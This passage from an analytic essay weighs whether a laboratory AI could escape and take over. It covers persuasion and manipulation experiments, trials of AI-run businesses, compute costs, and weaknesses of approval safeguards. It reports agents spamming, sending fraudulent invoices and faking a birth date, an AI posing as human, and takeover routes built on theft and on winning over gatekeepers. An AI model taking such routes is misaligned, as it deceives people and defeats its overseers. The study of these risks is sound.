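| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Three hours of conversations during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research and an hour and a half of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

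The AI's lead over the elite debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and the best fell 4 points short of the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human.

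The researchers then brought 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk with the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed someone's opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, but the increase was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger in that experiment.

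Slowing the AI down did close the gap. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second. When the researchers held another version to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. Multiplying average message length by the average number of messages gives about 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and fewer than 300 for a coached debater.

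Much of that extra text consisted of factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for only 75 per cent. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had lied.

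This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from volume, though the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't explain why more claims work better. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

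The tie at human speed matters as much for the scenario as the AI's wins. Yudkowsky argued that a superhuman mind would find words that no human could think of. In this experiment, the AI found about as good a case as a coached debater and presented much more of it. An AI can use that advantage fully with a gatekeeper who knows it is an AI. An AI that poses as a person to recruit a stranger has to give up most of the advantage, because typing 294 words in a second would reveal that it isn't human.

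These results suggest that skill alone makes a modest difference in a short conversation about policy. People who finished near the top of a tournament with 1,154 entrants had an effect 2.5 points larger than ordinary members of the public did. The results don't set an upper limit for future systems.

### From opinions to actions

An AI trying to escape would need to get people to act. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI raised average donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. However, the canvassers had to type, and they may do better in speech or face to face.

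Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of action in an earlier set of experiments, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations, which averaged seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

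The effect was much weaker when the request was tedious. Participants could also raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The AI added 2.3 clicks on average, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers excluded a petition about child poverty. Clicking is only a mild nuisance, so this is weak evidence about serious sacrifices, but it fits the later AI-box games, in which people became harder to persuade as they had more to lose.

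In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. Of the eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies added 23.7 points. With only eight strategies, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so a moderate one could still exist.

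Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. If the same is true inside a laboratory, an AI would do better to look for a sympathetic employee than to argue with a hostile gatekeeper. Someone who already thinks that the safeguards are excessive, or that the AI deserves better treatment, may need little persuasion to help it.

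*Love, Lies, and Language Models* comes closer to testing this kind of request, because its AI had a week to win people's trust. In this 2025 study of romance scams, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp every day with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. The AI sent its messages in short bursts, with delays and small typing errors, to look human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) did so for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human.

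Since this AI wrote slowly and briefly, it can't have won by giving people a large number of facts. Volunteers described it as a good listener, and they sent it between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. Attention may therefore help to persuade people in a long relationship, as information does in a short debate. But the study is tiny, and its volunteers came from a university community and its contacts and had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles. Installing an app during a study is a much smaller step than installing one on an employer's protected computer.

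### Whether manipulation works better than argument

In the scenario, the AI usually deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such tactics add to persuasion. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. The experiments covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

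Participants first stated their position on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then talked with a version of the model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Others talked with a version that had the same kind of hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive anyone. A control group turned over cards that favoured one option. Everyone then stated their position again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as signing a petition, donating a bonus, staking it on their investment plan or giving it up for a trial of a supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

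| Subject | Effect on beliefs, compared with the cards | Effect on behaviour, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed beliefs more | Both led more people to sign a petition; no detectable effect on donations |
| Investment | Both changed beliefs more | Both led more people to stake their bonus; no detectable effect on requests for professional advice |
| Health | The manipulative version brought more people over to its side; the other was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held | No detectable effect |

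The team checked for manipulative tactics only in the conversations about public policy, where 30.3 per cent of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 per cent of the other version's. But using these tactics more often did not reliably produce more influence. The two versions were about equally successful, except that the manipulative one was better at strengthening beliefs about investments and at bringing people over to its side on health.

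People were less likely to change their minds or act when the model had appealed to their fear or guilt, and more likely to change their minds when it had disparaged other groups or encouraged doubt about their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the team did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

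The cards were one-sided too, so the experiments measure how much a conversation adds to slanted text. The AI could therefore do badly simply because the cards did well. Akbulut and colleagues think this may have happened with health, where the cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually effective. Results also varied by location, with participants in India differing from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

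A laboratory AI therefore couldn't assume that a method that worked on investors would work on engineers. Its developers also couldn't reliably detect persuasion by searching its conversations for threats, guilt and false urgency, because the AI might persuade staff with a calm, selective list of facts.

### How long the effects last and how many people they reach

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people from their expert comparison. Among the 2,782 who answered again about policy, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the fundraising experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave. In the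 Levers experiments, about two fifths of the effect remained after a month.

Whether this decline matters depends on the plan. If the AI needs someone to connect a cable, it doesn't matter if that person changes their mind a month later. In the 2025 version of the story, Sable relies on human helpers for much longer, and would have to keep talking to them or give them some other reason to keep helping. Nobody has tested how well repeated conversations would preserve the effect.

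Even a very persuasive AI needs people to discuss the right subject with it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot for eight more weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

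The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert effect corresponds to 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, and the effect of the open conversation corresponds to 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers had chosen basic income because it fits into conversations about work, money and AI, but after five weeks only a third of the group with the covert version had seen it mentioned. They then added an economic news story and some suggested questions about the economy to the chatbot. The group used the chatbot for 92,308 sessions in all, but 40 per cent of its members never saw a mention.

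Limited reach can't explain the whole difference, though. If all of the covert effect came from the 60 per cent who did see a mention, their opinions moved by about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The chatbot's instructions allowed at most one passing mention of basic income in a relevant session, and it could not have argued at length without being noticed.

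A released AI that tried to win over the public in secret would face the same problem. The subject of the AI's freedom comes up much more easily in a laboratory, because the staff spend their days discussing its tests, permissions and hardware with it. But open argument seems to work best, and an alert employee would report an AI that openly argued for more freedom.

### Asking someone to break a rule

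These experiments show that AI can already outdo human experts at changing the opinions of willing strangers by text, and at getting them to make small donations. They do not show that it could get a guarded person to break a rule at personal risk. Participants had volunteered and were paid to talk, and a bad decision meant losing a small bonus or giving a signature they might regret. A laboratory employee might know that the AI has reasons to mislead people, could ask a colleague for advice or end the conversation, and might lose a job by giving in. Researchers could hardly test this realistically without putting people's livelihoods at risk.

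Sceptics can therefore accept every result above and still think that a well-briefed gatekeeper would be safe. Believers can answer, correctly, that the AI in the scenario is a superintelligence and that experiments with much weaker systems can't reveal its limits. But its power over people is then an extrapolation, and so far AI's measured advantage in debate has come from how much it writes.

A more worrying interpretation of the same evidence is that an AI wouldn't need extraordinary skill, because it can hold many conversations at once and may need only a few susceptible people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, based on the petition study, that getting people to engage may matter more than finding the right technique. At 14 minutes per conversation, an AI holding 1,000 at a time would complete about 100,000 in a day, while a human persuader working eight hours at the same pace would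 complete 34.

Romance scammers already select their victims in this way. Insiders interviewed for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that scammers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep having doubts, and concentrate on the rest. About 87 per cent of the workers handle the early, mostly scripted conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said AI was part of their daily operations, and some groups were testing software that lets one worker chat with several victims at once. The bosses still gave the final stage, in which the victim hands over the money, to their most experienced people, and the insiders considered this stage too important to leave to a machine.

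A modest average effect can also make a large difference at the extremes. Suppose that people's willingness to break a serious rule follows a bell curve, and that only those more than three standard deviations above the average, about one person in 740, would do it. In the chatbot experiment, the open conversation moved opinions about basic income by 0.36 standard deviations. If a conversation raised everybody's willingness to break the rule by the same amount, about one person in 240 would do it, tripling the number of potential helpers. Nobody knows whether willingness to break rules shifts as easily as opinions do.

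How much this helps the AI depends on how many people it can reach. Among 100,000 members of the public, the number of willing helpers would rise from about 135 to about 415, while the chance of finding at least one among ten gatekeepers would rise from 1.3 to 4.1 per cent. The increase is therefore much more useful to an AI that is already online and can reach many people than to one that is still trying to get out. Even so, most of the 415 would have no access to a laboratory, a data centre or a large bank account.

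## Turning influence into money, machines and authority

Even a helper with no access to anything valuable can let an AI use their name and bank account, and can carry out physical tasks for it. The AI then has to turn this help into substantial money, computing power and authority. Money is the easiest of the three to study, because several organisations have let AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) run real businesses.

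### Earning money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests AI safety and runs vending machines in several offices. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the AI chooses the stock, prices and suppliers for these machines, while people restock them and help with orders for a fee. Claude lost money, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts how staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

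For a second phase, Anthropic gave the AI software to track customers and added machines in New York and London. Newer models ran the business, and losing weeks became rare. But to get rich, an AI has to resist persuasion as well as use it, and people could still manipulate this one. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

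Within a year, Andon Labs had moved on to AI-run shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). An agent based on Google's Gemini ran a café in Stockholm on a $21,000 budget. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, apparently because it lost track of what it had already bought. After about a month, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

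AI does better in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending business for a year and deal with suppliers who try to take advantage of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first, finishing with an average of $15,515. However, the model doesn't have to find customers as a real business would, because the simulation supplies them.

A newer trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, also lets the AI choose what business to start. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November 2026 and ran them for 77 hours. All fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that together they made 12 sales, took in $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little. It sold nothing, and it turned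 away customers it could have served because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly.

Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly of funeral programmes and of reports that builders need for permits. It took in $698 and lost $1,013 across its five businesses, so it must have spent about $1,710. All its customers came through Google Ads, and 1.7 per cent of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At that higher rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, and Fable would have come close to breaking even, ignoring the cost of computing and of filling the extra orders.

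The rules of that trial banned unsolicited messages. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a trial with fewer restrictions. Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a forum and sent them so much spam that one complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether anyone would have paid, but fraud this crude would soon attract attention.

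| Trial | What people supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shop, first phase | A shop with customers in the building; restocking and help with orders | A loss |
| Anthropic's shop, second phase | The same, with better software and more machines | Few loss-making weeks |
| Stockholm café | $21,000; staff to do all the physical work | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent |
| Bottleneck Labs | $300 and a computer for each model | No revenue in 72 hours |
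| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000 for each business; a US bank account, debit card, payment service, web hosting, browser and email; a person to handle some requests | 12 sales and 15 losses in 77 hours |

AI is much better at paid work when someone else has found the client. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the same model that lost $1,013 for Andon Labs.

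The work is therefore becoming a smaller obstacle than finding clients, winning their trust and receiving their money. One willing helper could solve part of that problem, because a freelancer with a bank account and a good reputation already has most of what Andon Labs had to supply. Identity checks would stop an AI without a helper only if they actually verified who was signing up. Gemini 4 Neon twice got through a sign-up form by making up a date of birth, which Fable refused to do.

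### Renting machines

A month has about 730 hours, so the rent for the hardware that runs a model is:

monthly cost = number of chips × hourly price of a chip × 730

The table assumes $2 an hour for a data-centre chip, as in the earlier estimate of training costs. At $4, every figure doubles.

| What the AI runs on | Chips | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| One chip, roughly what Byrnes expects a human-level AI to need | 1 | $1,460 |
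| One ordinary server | 8 | $11,680 |
| Enough 80-gigabyte chips to hold Sable's eight terabytes | 100 | $146,000 |
| The chips that Sable steals | 2,000 | $2.9 million |

Actual bills are similar. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial used about $2,800 of computing in 72 hours, or $400 each. That is roughly $4,000 a month per agent, even though almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time. The cost per copy falls when many copies share a server, because the chips can work on several conversations at once.

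An AI could pay for a lot of hardware through honest work, but it would take months. Suppose an AI on one eight-chip server earned $50 an hour around the clock. It would make $36,500 a month, enough to rent three servers. If it earned as much on every new server, the number of servers would triple each month, reaching 729 after six months. Those servers would hold about 5,800 chips, nearly three times as many as Sable steals. If ten copies could share each server and all find work, the same growth would take about two months. A fast takeoff would need money faster than this, which probably means theft.

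The owners of rented machines can also switch them off if a payment fails or the police contact them. Evaluators already test, under controlled conditions, whether models can copy themselves to other machines or evade safeguards, but a copy that escaped would still need hardware to run on.

### Life outside the data centre

In the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes and a critic argued about whether a superintelligence could support itself outside the AI companies. The critic thinks it could not at present, because a large model has to be split across many chips that constantly exchange data. Inside a server, Nvidia's H100 chips can do this at up to 900 gigabytes a second. A home connection of 100 megabits a second is 72,000 times slower, so thousands of hacked home computers running a large model together would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. The critic concludes that an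 AI's only real hope of gaining power is to run secretly on its developer's own machines, where the developer can look for it.

Byrnes replies that a future superintelligence will need far less hardware, and that running a model takes much less computing power than training one. He expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AIs running at human speed almost as soon as the first one exists. The critic also expects AI to become more efficient, but thinks that by the time a superintelligence fits on a personal computer, earlier systems that need more hardware will already have settled the outcome. Another commenter expects somebody to automate much of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

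The critic is right that home computers can't run a model that needs a hundred closely linked chips. But cloud companies also rent out linked chips, so an AI with money or a stolen account would not be limited to its developer's data centre. If the future system is as small as Byrnes expects, the objection no longer applies.

The two also disagree about upkeep. Chips need electricity and spare parts, which people currently provide. The critic argues that an AI that overthrew civilisation before it had automated the economy would lose its power supply within days and its industry soon after. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which every human dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge another chip and panel to run a second copy of the AI, and they build more robots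 from scrap. Solar panels last about thirty years, so the AI has plenty of time to work out how to make new chips.

The critic had assumed that the AI depended on the electricity grid. Once Byrnes pointed out that the panel worked without it, the critic agreed that the AI could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. Given Byrnes's assumptions, then, an AI could eventually do without people, but it's still unclear how long it would need them first. Sceptics add that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from design to full production, and that chip factories take years and billions of dollars to build. An AI in a hurry would have to use existing industry.

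Byrnes thinks that within days or weeks, a laboratory AI might earn or steal enormous sums, break into almost every computer, and get people all over the world to work for it by hiring, bribing, tricking or threatening them. It would then need a great many people to obey it, but it would not need its own factories.

### Getting past the second signature

Luuk argues that the design of organisations limits what manipulation can achieve, because a persuaded person can hand over only what that person controls. An organisation can divide a sensitive task between several people, check identities independently and limit how much authority anyone can delegate. A large payment or a change to a power station then needs a second person to confirm it through a separate channel or with a physical key, so an AI that has completely won over one employee still does not have decisive control.

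An invented example shows how much requiring independent approvals could help. Suppose an AI can persuade 5 per cent of the people who approve such requests, and it tries a hundred organisations. If each organisation requires one approval, the AI has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance falls to 22 per cent with two independent approvals and about 1 per cent with three. But if, half the time, the second person approves only because the first did, the chance with two approvals rises to 93 per cent.

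Believers in a fast takeover reply more broadly that every sufficiently complex system contains some flaw that would give an attacker control of it, and that a superintelligence will find it. Luuk accepts that if this were true, restricting an AI's access would ultimately be futile, and the only protection left would be to build an AI that does not want to take over. However, superintelligence does not guarantee that such a flaw exists. The AI also has to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. Whether it can do this depends on the system it is attacking.

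Luuk is right that the believers' premise needs evidence, but so does confidence in any particular safeguard. AI agents broke into several companies' systems during tests in 2026. An attacker can also choose its target, so a careful bank's controls won't stop an AI that can get what it needs from a careless one.

Luuk concedes that these protections are weakest where everything happens inside computers. Automated payments can move money in less than a second, and anyone with the right password can reconfigure a cloud service, so an attack may be over before a person looks at it. Luuk would therefore require a physical step, such as turning a key, for the most dangerous actions. Companies have a reason to resist, because approvals slow down the automation they are paying for.

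Andon Labs gave Claude authority over the staff of a shop in San Francisco, and Claude dismissed one of them, according to *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that the AI had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. Andon Labs could still revoke Claude's authority, whereas a takeover requires authority that nobody can revoke.

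### Leading large numbers of people

Sceptics doubt that an AI could get that kind of authority by manipulating people. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler owed their power more to personal presence, skill as speakers and, in some cases, victories than to intelligence. It isn't clear how an AI that communicates by text or video would inspire the same loyalty. It could use a human front man, but it would then depend on that person to keep its followers loyal. Bribes and threats might work instead, though successful leaders have not relied mainly on either.

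Each of these resources also gives opponents something to attack. Governments can freeze an AI's bank accounts and could blockade any territory it held. Vladimir Putin has a state, an army and a nuclear arsenal, yet he still has great difficulty imposing his will on neighbouring countries.

In the argument under the post, Byrnes asks why people should manage to shut down an AI when they failed to jail Stalin for seizing power in bad ways, though they could have. Stalin became a dictator with ordinary human intelligence and charisma. The critic answers that Stalin was patient, already held a powerful post as General Secretary, made and broke alliances for years, and took over a state that other people had built and kept running. The critic expects a successful AI takeover to look much the same, and argues that most coups succeed because one group convinces everybody that everybody else is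 about to obey it, rather than because it wins a battle.

Both are probably right about Stalin. His rise shows that a society can fail to stop someone whose ambitions are visible, but it took years, so it is much better evidence that an AI could take over than that it could do so quickly. An AI could shorten the process by talking to millions of people at once, but the measured effects of AI persuasion fade quickly, so loyalty built on conversation may be shallow.

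In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano says he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly and effectively governments would respond to the possibility. A developer with overwhelming power would threaten every existing state, and states would recognize the threat. The same should apply to an AI acting for itself, if anyone notices it in time. Christiano still sees a good chance of an abrupt AI coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist, but expects that it would come after weaker AI systems had already transformed the world.

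### Free energy

In their disagreement, Christiano and Byrnes both use the term *free energy* for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet exploited. Byrnes's examples include profitable business ideas that no one has tried, chips that nobody has hacked or secured, and people open to manipulation whom nobody has manipulated or taught to resist. The amount of free energy depends on who is looking, so a superintelligence may find many bargains in a market where human traders can find none.

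Christiano hopes that well-behaved AI will use up the free energy first. If thousands of companies run capable AI agents, those agents will take the easy profits, fix software flaws and compete for hardware, leaving much less for an escaped AI to exploit than it would find today. If they bid up the rent of a chip from $2 an hour to $20, for example, the hundred chips that Sable's weights occupy would cost $1.46 million a month instead of $146,000.

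Byrnes thinks this underestimates the superintelligence that arrives last. If AI of mediocre human ability spreads everywhere over five years and takes every opportunity it can see, a superintelligence that then appears will still see opportunities it missed, and can outbid or crush all its predecessors. An intermediate stage of genius-level AI would not help, in Byrnes's view, because at least one of the steps would still be big enough to open up an enormous number of unexploited opportunities at once. Only a far more gradual progression would prevent this, and Byrnes considers that implausible.

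A well-behaved AI would also leave some opportunities alone. A commenter under Christiano's essay points out that people may not trust even a friendly AI to secure their nuclear weapons, or to break into somebody else's. Some defences would break laws or cross borders. An AI without such scruples could use the opportunities that well-behaved AIs had left, and could attack wherever defence was hardest.

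Christiano's argument works best for ordinary resources with a market price, such as chips and advertising, because anyone's agents can legally compete for them. It works less well for theft and sabotage, where removing the opportunity means fixing every weakness before somebody finds it. Its overall strength depends on how much AI improves from one generation to the next, the same question that divided the two over gradual progress.

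Hanson objects to the idea of a lone takeover because law, competition and rivals all resist a newcomer. A company with unusually high profits attracts imitators, and buying chips in bulk pushes up their price. Victims of theft call the police and warn one another. An AI with a small lead would have to overcome all of this at once, while its rivals used AI of their own. With a large enough lead, it might get what it wanted before they organised any resistance, so the strength of this objection also depends on how large the step in capability is.

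Widespread AI agents make it harder in some ways for an escaped AI to gain power, because they can watch for fraud, test software for flaws and give all its rivals better tools. But they also make an escaped AI harder to notice. In 2020 a bank would have found it very odd for a computer program to open a business, hire staff and buy advertising by itself. By December 2026 Andon Labs had a platform for AI-run companies, and an escaped AI could pass for another agent working on somebody's behalf.

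Agents also bring new weaknesses. A company that gives an agent a debit card and the power to sign contracts has created another gatekeeper, and the reporters who emptied the newsroom shop got past one without superhuman skill. The greatest danger is to the safeguard of requiring a second signature. If one agent approves another's requests and both are copies of the same model, an argument that persuades the first will probably persuade the second, so two approvals will protect the company little better than one.

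## Whether it could happen by accident

Nobody in the scenario wants the AI to take over. In the 2025 version, Galvanic only wants Sable to be better at mathematics, and loses control of it because of several events the company did not foresee. A sceptic can accept that each step is possible and still doubt that all of them would happen together by accident to a well-meaning developer.

### Three accidents in one system

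The scenario combines three kinds of accident. First, training produces a system far more capable than its developers planned for, so their tests and security suit a much weaker one. Second, training gives the system a goal its developers did not want, such as getting a high score instead of doing good work. Third, the system can reach people, networks or machines that its developers believed they had closed off.

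Developers could probably cope with any one of these. They would welcome a model that was surprisingly good at everything and did what they wanted. A model with a bad goal but only ordinary ability will usually fail clumsily enough for somebody to notice. A wrongly configured network does little harm if the model connected to it sticks to its task. A sudden takeover requires all three to occur in the same system before anyone corrects any of them.

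These conditions need not arise from separate accidents, though. Bostrom's AI may start out confined and talk a gatekeeper into giving it outside access, so that its jump in ability leads to its access. Believers and sceptics disagree mostly about how far one accident would lead to the others.

### The case against a coincidence

Kaj Sotala describes the sceptics' objection in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). They take the argument for danger to require a series of events, in which the AI escapes, becomes powerful enough to take over, and then does so before anybody notices. If any of these events doesn't happen, the argument fails. Luuk's list of conditions for a fast catastrophe has a similar form.

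Suppose a takeover needs five conditions: the three accidents, skill at manipulating people, and an unguarded route to money and machines. (The probabilities here and in the next few paragraphs are invented.) If each condition has an independent 50 per cent chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Each further independent condition with a 50 per cent chance halves that figure.

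Sceptics also expect weaker systems to fail visibly. If ability grows gradually, they expect some model to try to manipulate people and do it badly before any model does it well, and they expect the developer to respond by changing the training. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users fits this pattern, since the company withdrew it within days.

On this view, nobody would build a skilled manipulator by accident either, because it is so hard to arrange for an AI to practice on people. The argument is strong for the small, closed project of the older stories but weaker for a large company, whose models pick up some persuasive skill from general ability and users' ratings. That skill may not be enough to get a wary employee to break a rule.

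The 3 per cent depends on the conditions being independent. If one very capable system tends to satisfy all of them, each might have a 90 per cent chance, and the total becomes 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. High ability plausibly makes several of them more likely, since it would help an AI to influence people, find gaps in its developer's security and spot badly guarded money. It does not obviously make an unintended goal more likely, because a very capable system might do exactly what its developers wanted. If that condition stays at 50 per cent and the other four are at 90, the total is 33 per cent, so people who think the scenario is likely need a separate argument that the AI would have an unintended goal.

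The chance of all three accidents happening together also rises with the number of training runs. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance in any run, all three would occur in one run in a thousand. Over 500 runs, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent.

That calculation treats the runs as independent. If the 0.1 per cent instead reflects doubt about whether current methods can produce a sudden jump at all, the answer is the same for all 500 runs, and the chance stays at 0.1 per cent however many there are. The true chance is probably somewhere in between, because companies share most of their methods but differ in their security and in what they reward.

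### Routes that need fewer accidents

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, concedes that critics are right about the classic story, which has too many specific details. Sotala's answer is that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that there are several routes to disaster and any one of them is enough. (A conjunctive risk needs all of its conditions to hold.)

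An AI might not need superintelligence to gain power if it were good enough at one "crucial capability", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation. It might not need to escape either, since its developers could free it for profit, for ethical or criminal reasons, out of desperation, or because they were confident it was safe. Even a confined AI could effectively run a company if its advice had never been wrong and no manager wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. Where several AIs compete, one might attack early despite a poor chance of success because waiting would make its chances worse.

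These routes make some kind of catastrophe more likely, but many of them are slow or happen in the open. They do less to support the claim that one laboratory AI could quickly and accidentally gain power over everybody.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combine both kinds of reasoning in a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. Near the top are six conditions that must all hold:

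- AI can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting.

Alternative routes to these conditions branch out below. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they considered many of the values highly uncertain.

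Invented figures can show how much the branches matter. If each of the three accidents has only one possible route, with a 10 per cent chance, all three happen together 0.1 per cent of the time. If each has five independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance, then every accident has a 41 per cent chance and all three happen together about 7 per cent of the time. The disaster is then about seventy times as likely, though still improbable. Developers could prevent it by reliably blocking any one of the conditions at the top of the tree, but that would mean closing every route beneath that condition.

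The best-known estimate that multiplies the probabilities of several steps comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. It breaks the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and judges the probability of each assuming the earlier ones are true, rather than treating them as independent. The result was about 5 per cent, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent a year later. If all six premises had the same probability, raising it from 61 to 68 per cent would be enough to double the result from about 5 to 10 per cent. Carlsmith puts less weight than other writers on extremely rapid progress or on one actor dominating the world, so neither figure is an estimate of the chance of a sudden takeover by a laboratory AI.

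Since Sotala wrote, one of the three accidents has become partly unnecessary, because developers now routinely give AI agents software tools, internet access, users and large amounts of compute. Agents are not much use without them. In the invented example, where each accident has a 10 per cent chance, granting this access on purpose raises the chance that all three conditions are met from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

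Byrnes thinks a single training run might go from unimpressive to superintelligent, though this depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. If he is right, much of the coincidence disappears. He also expects that nobody would deploy such a system, even inside the company that built it, before it took over. People would then lose the sceptics' best safeguard, which is the chance to watch a weaker version fail.

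### The break-in at Hugging Face

Several AI companies had accidents in 2026 that involved access to the outside world. In the largest, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

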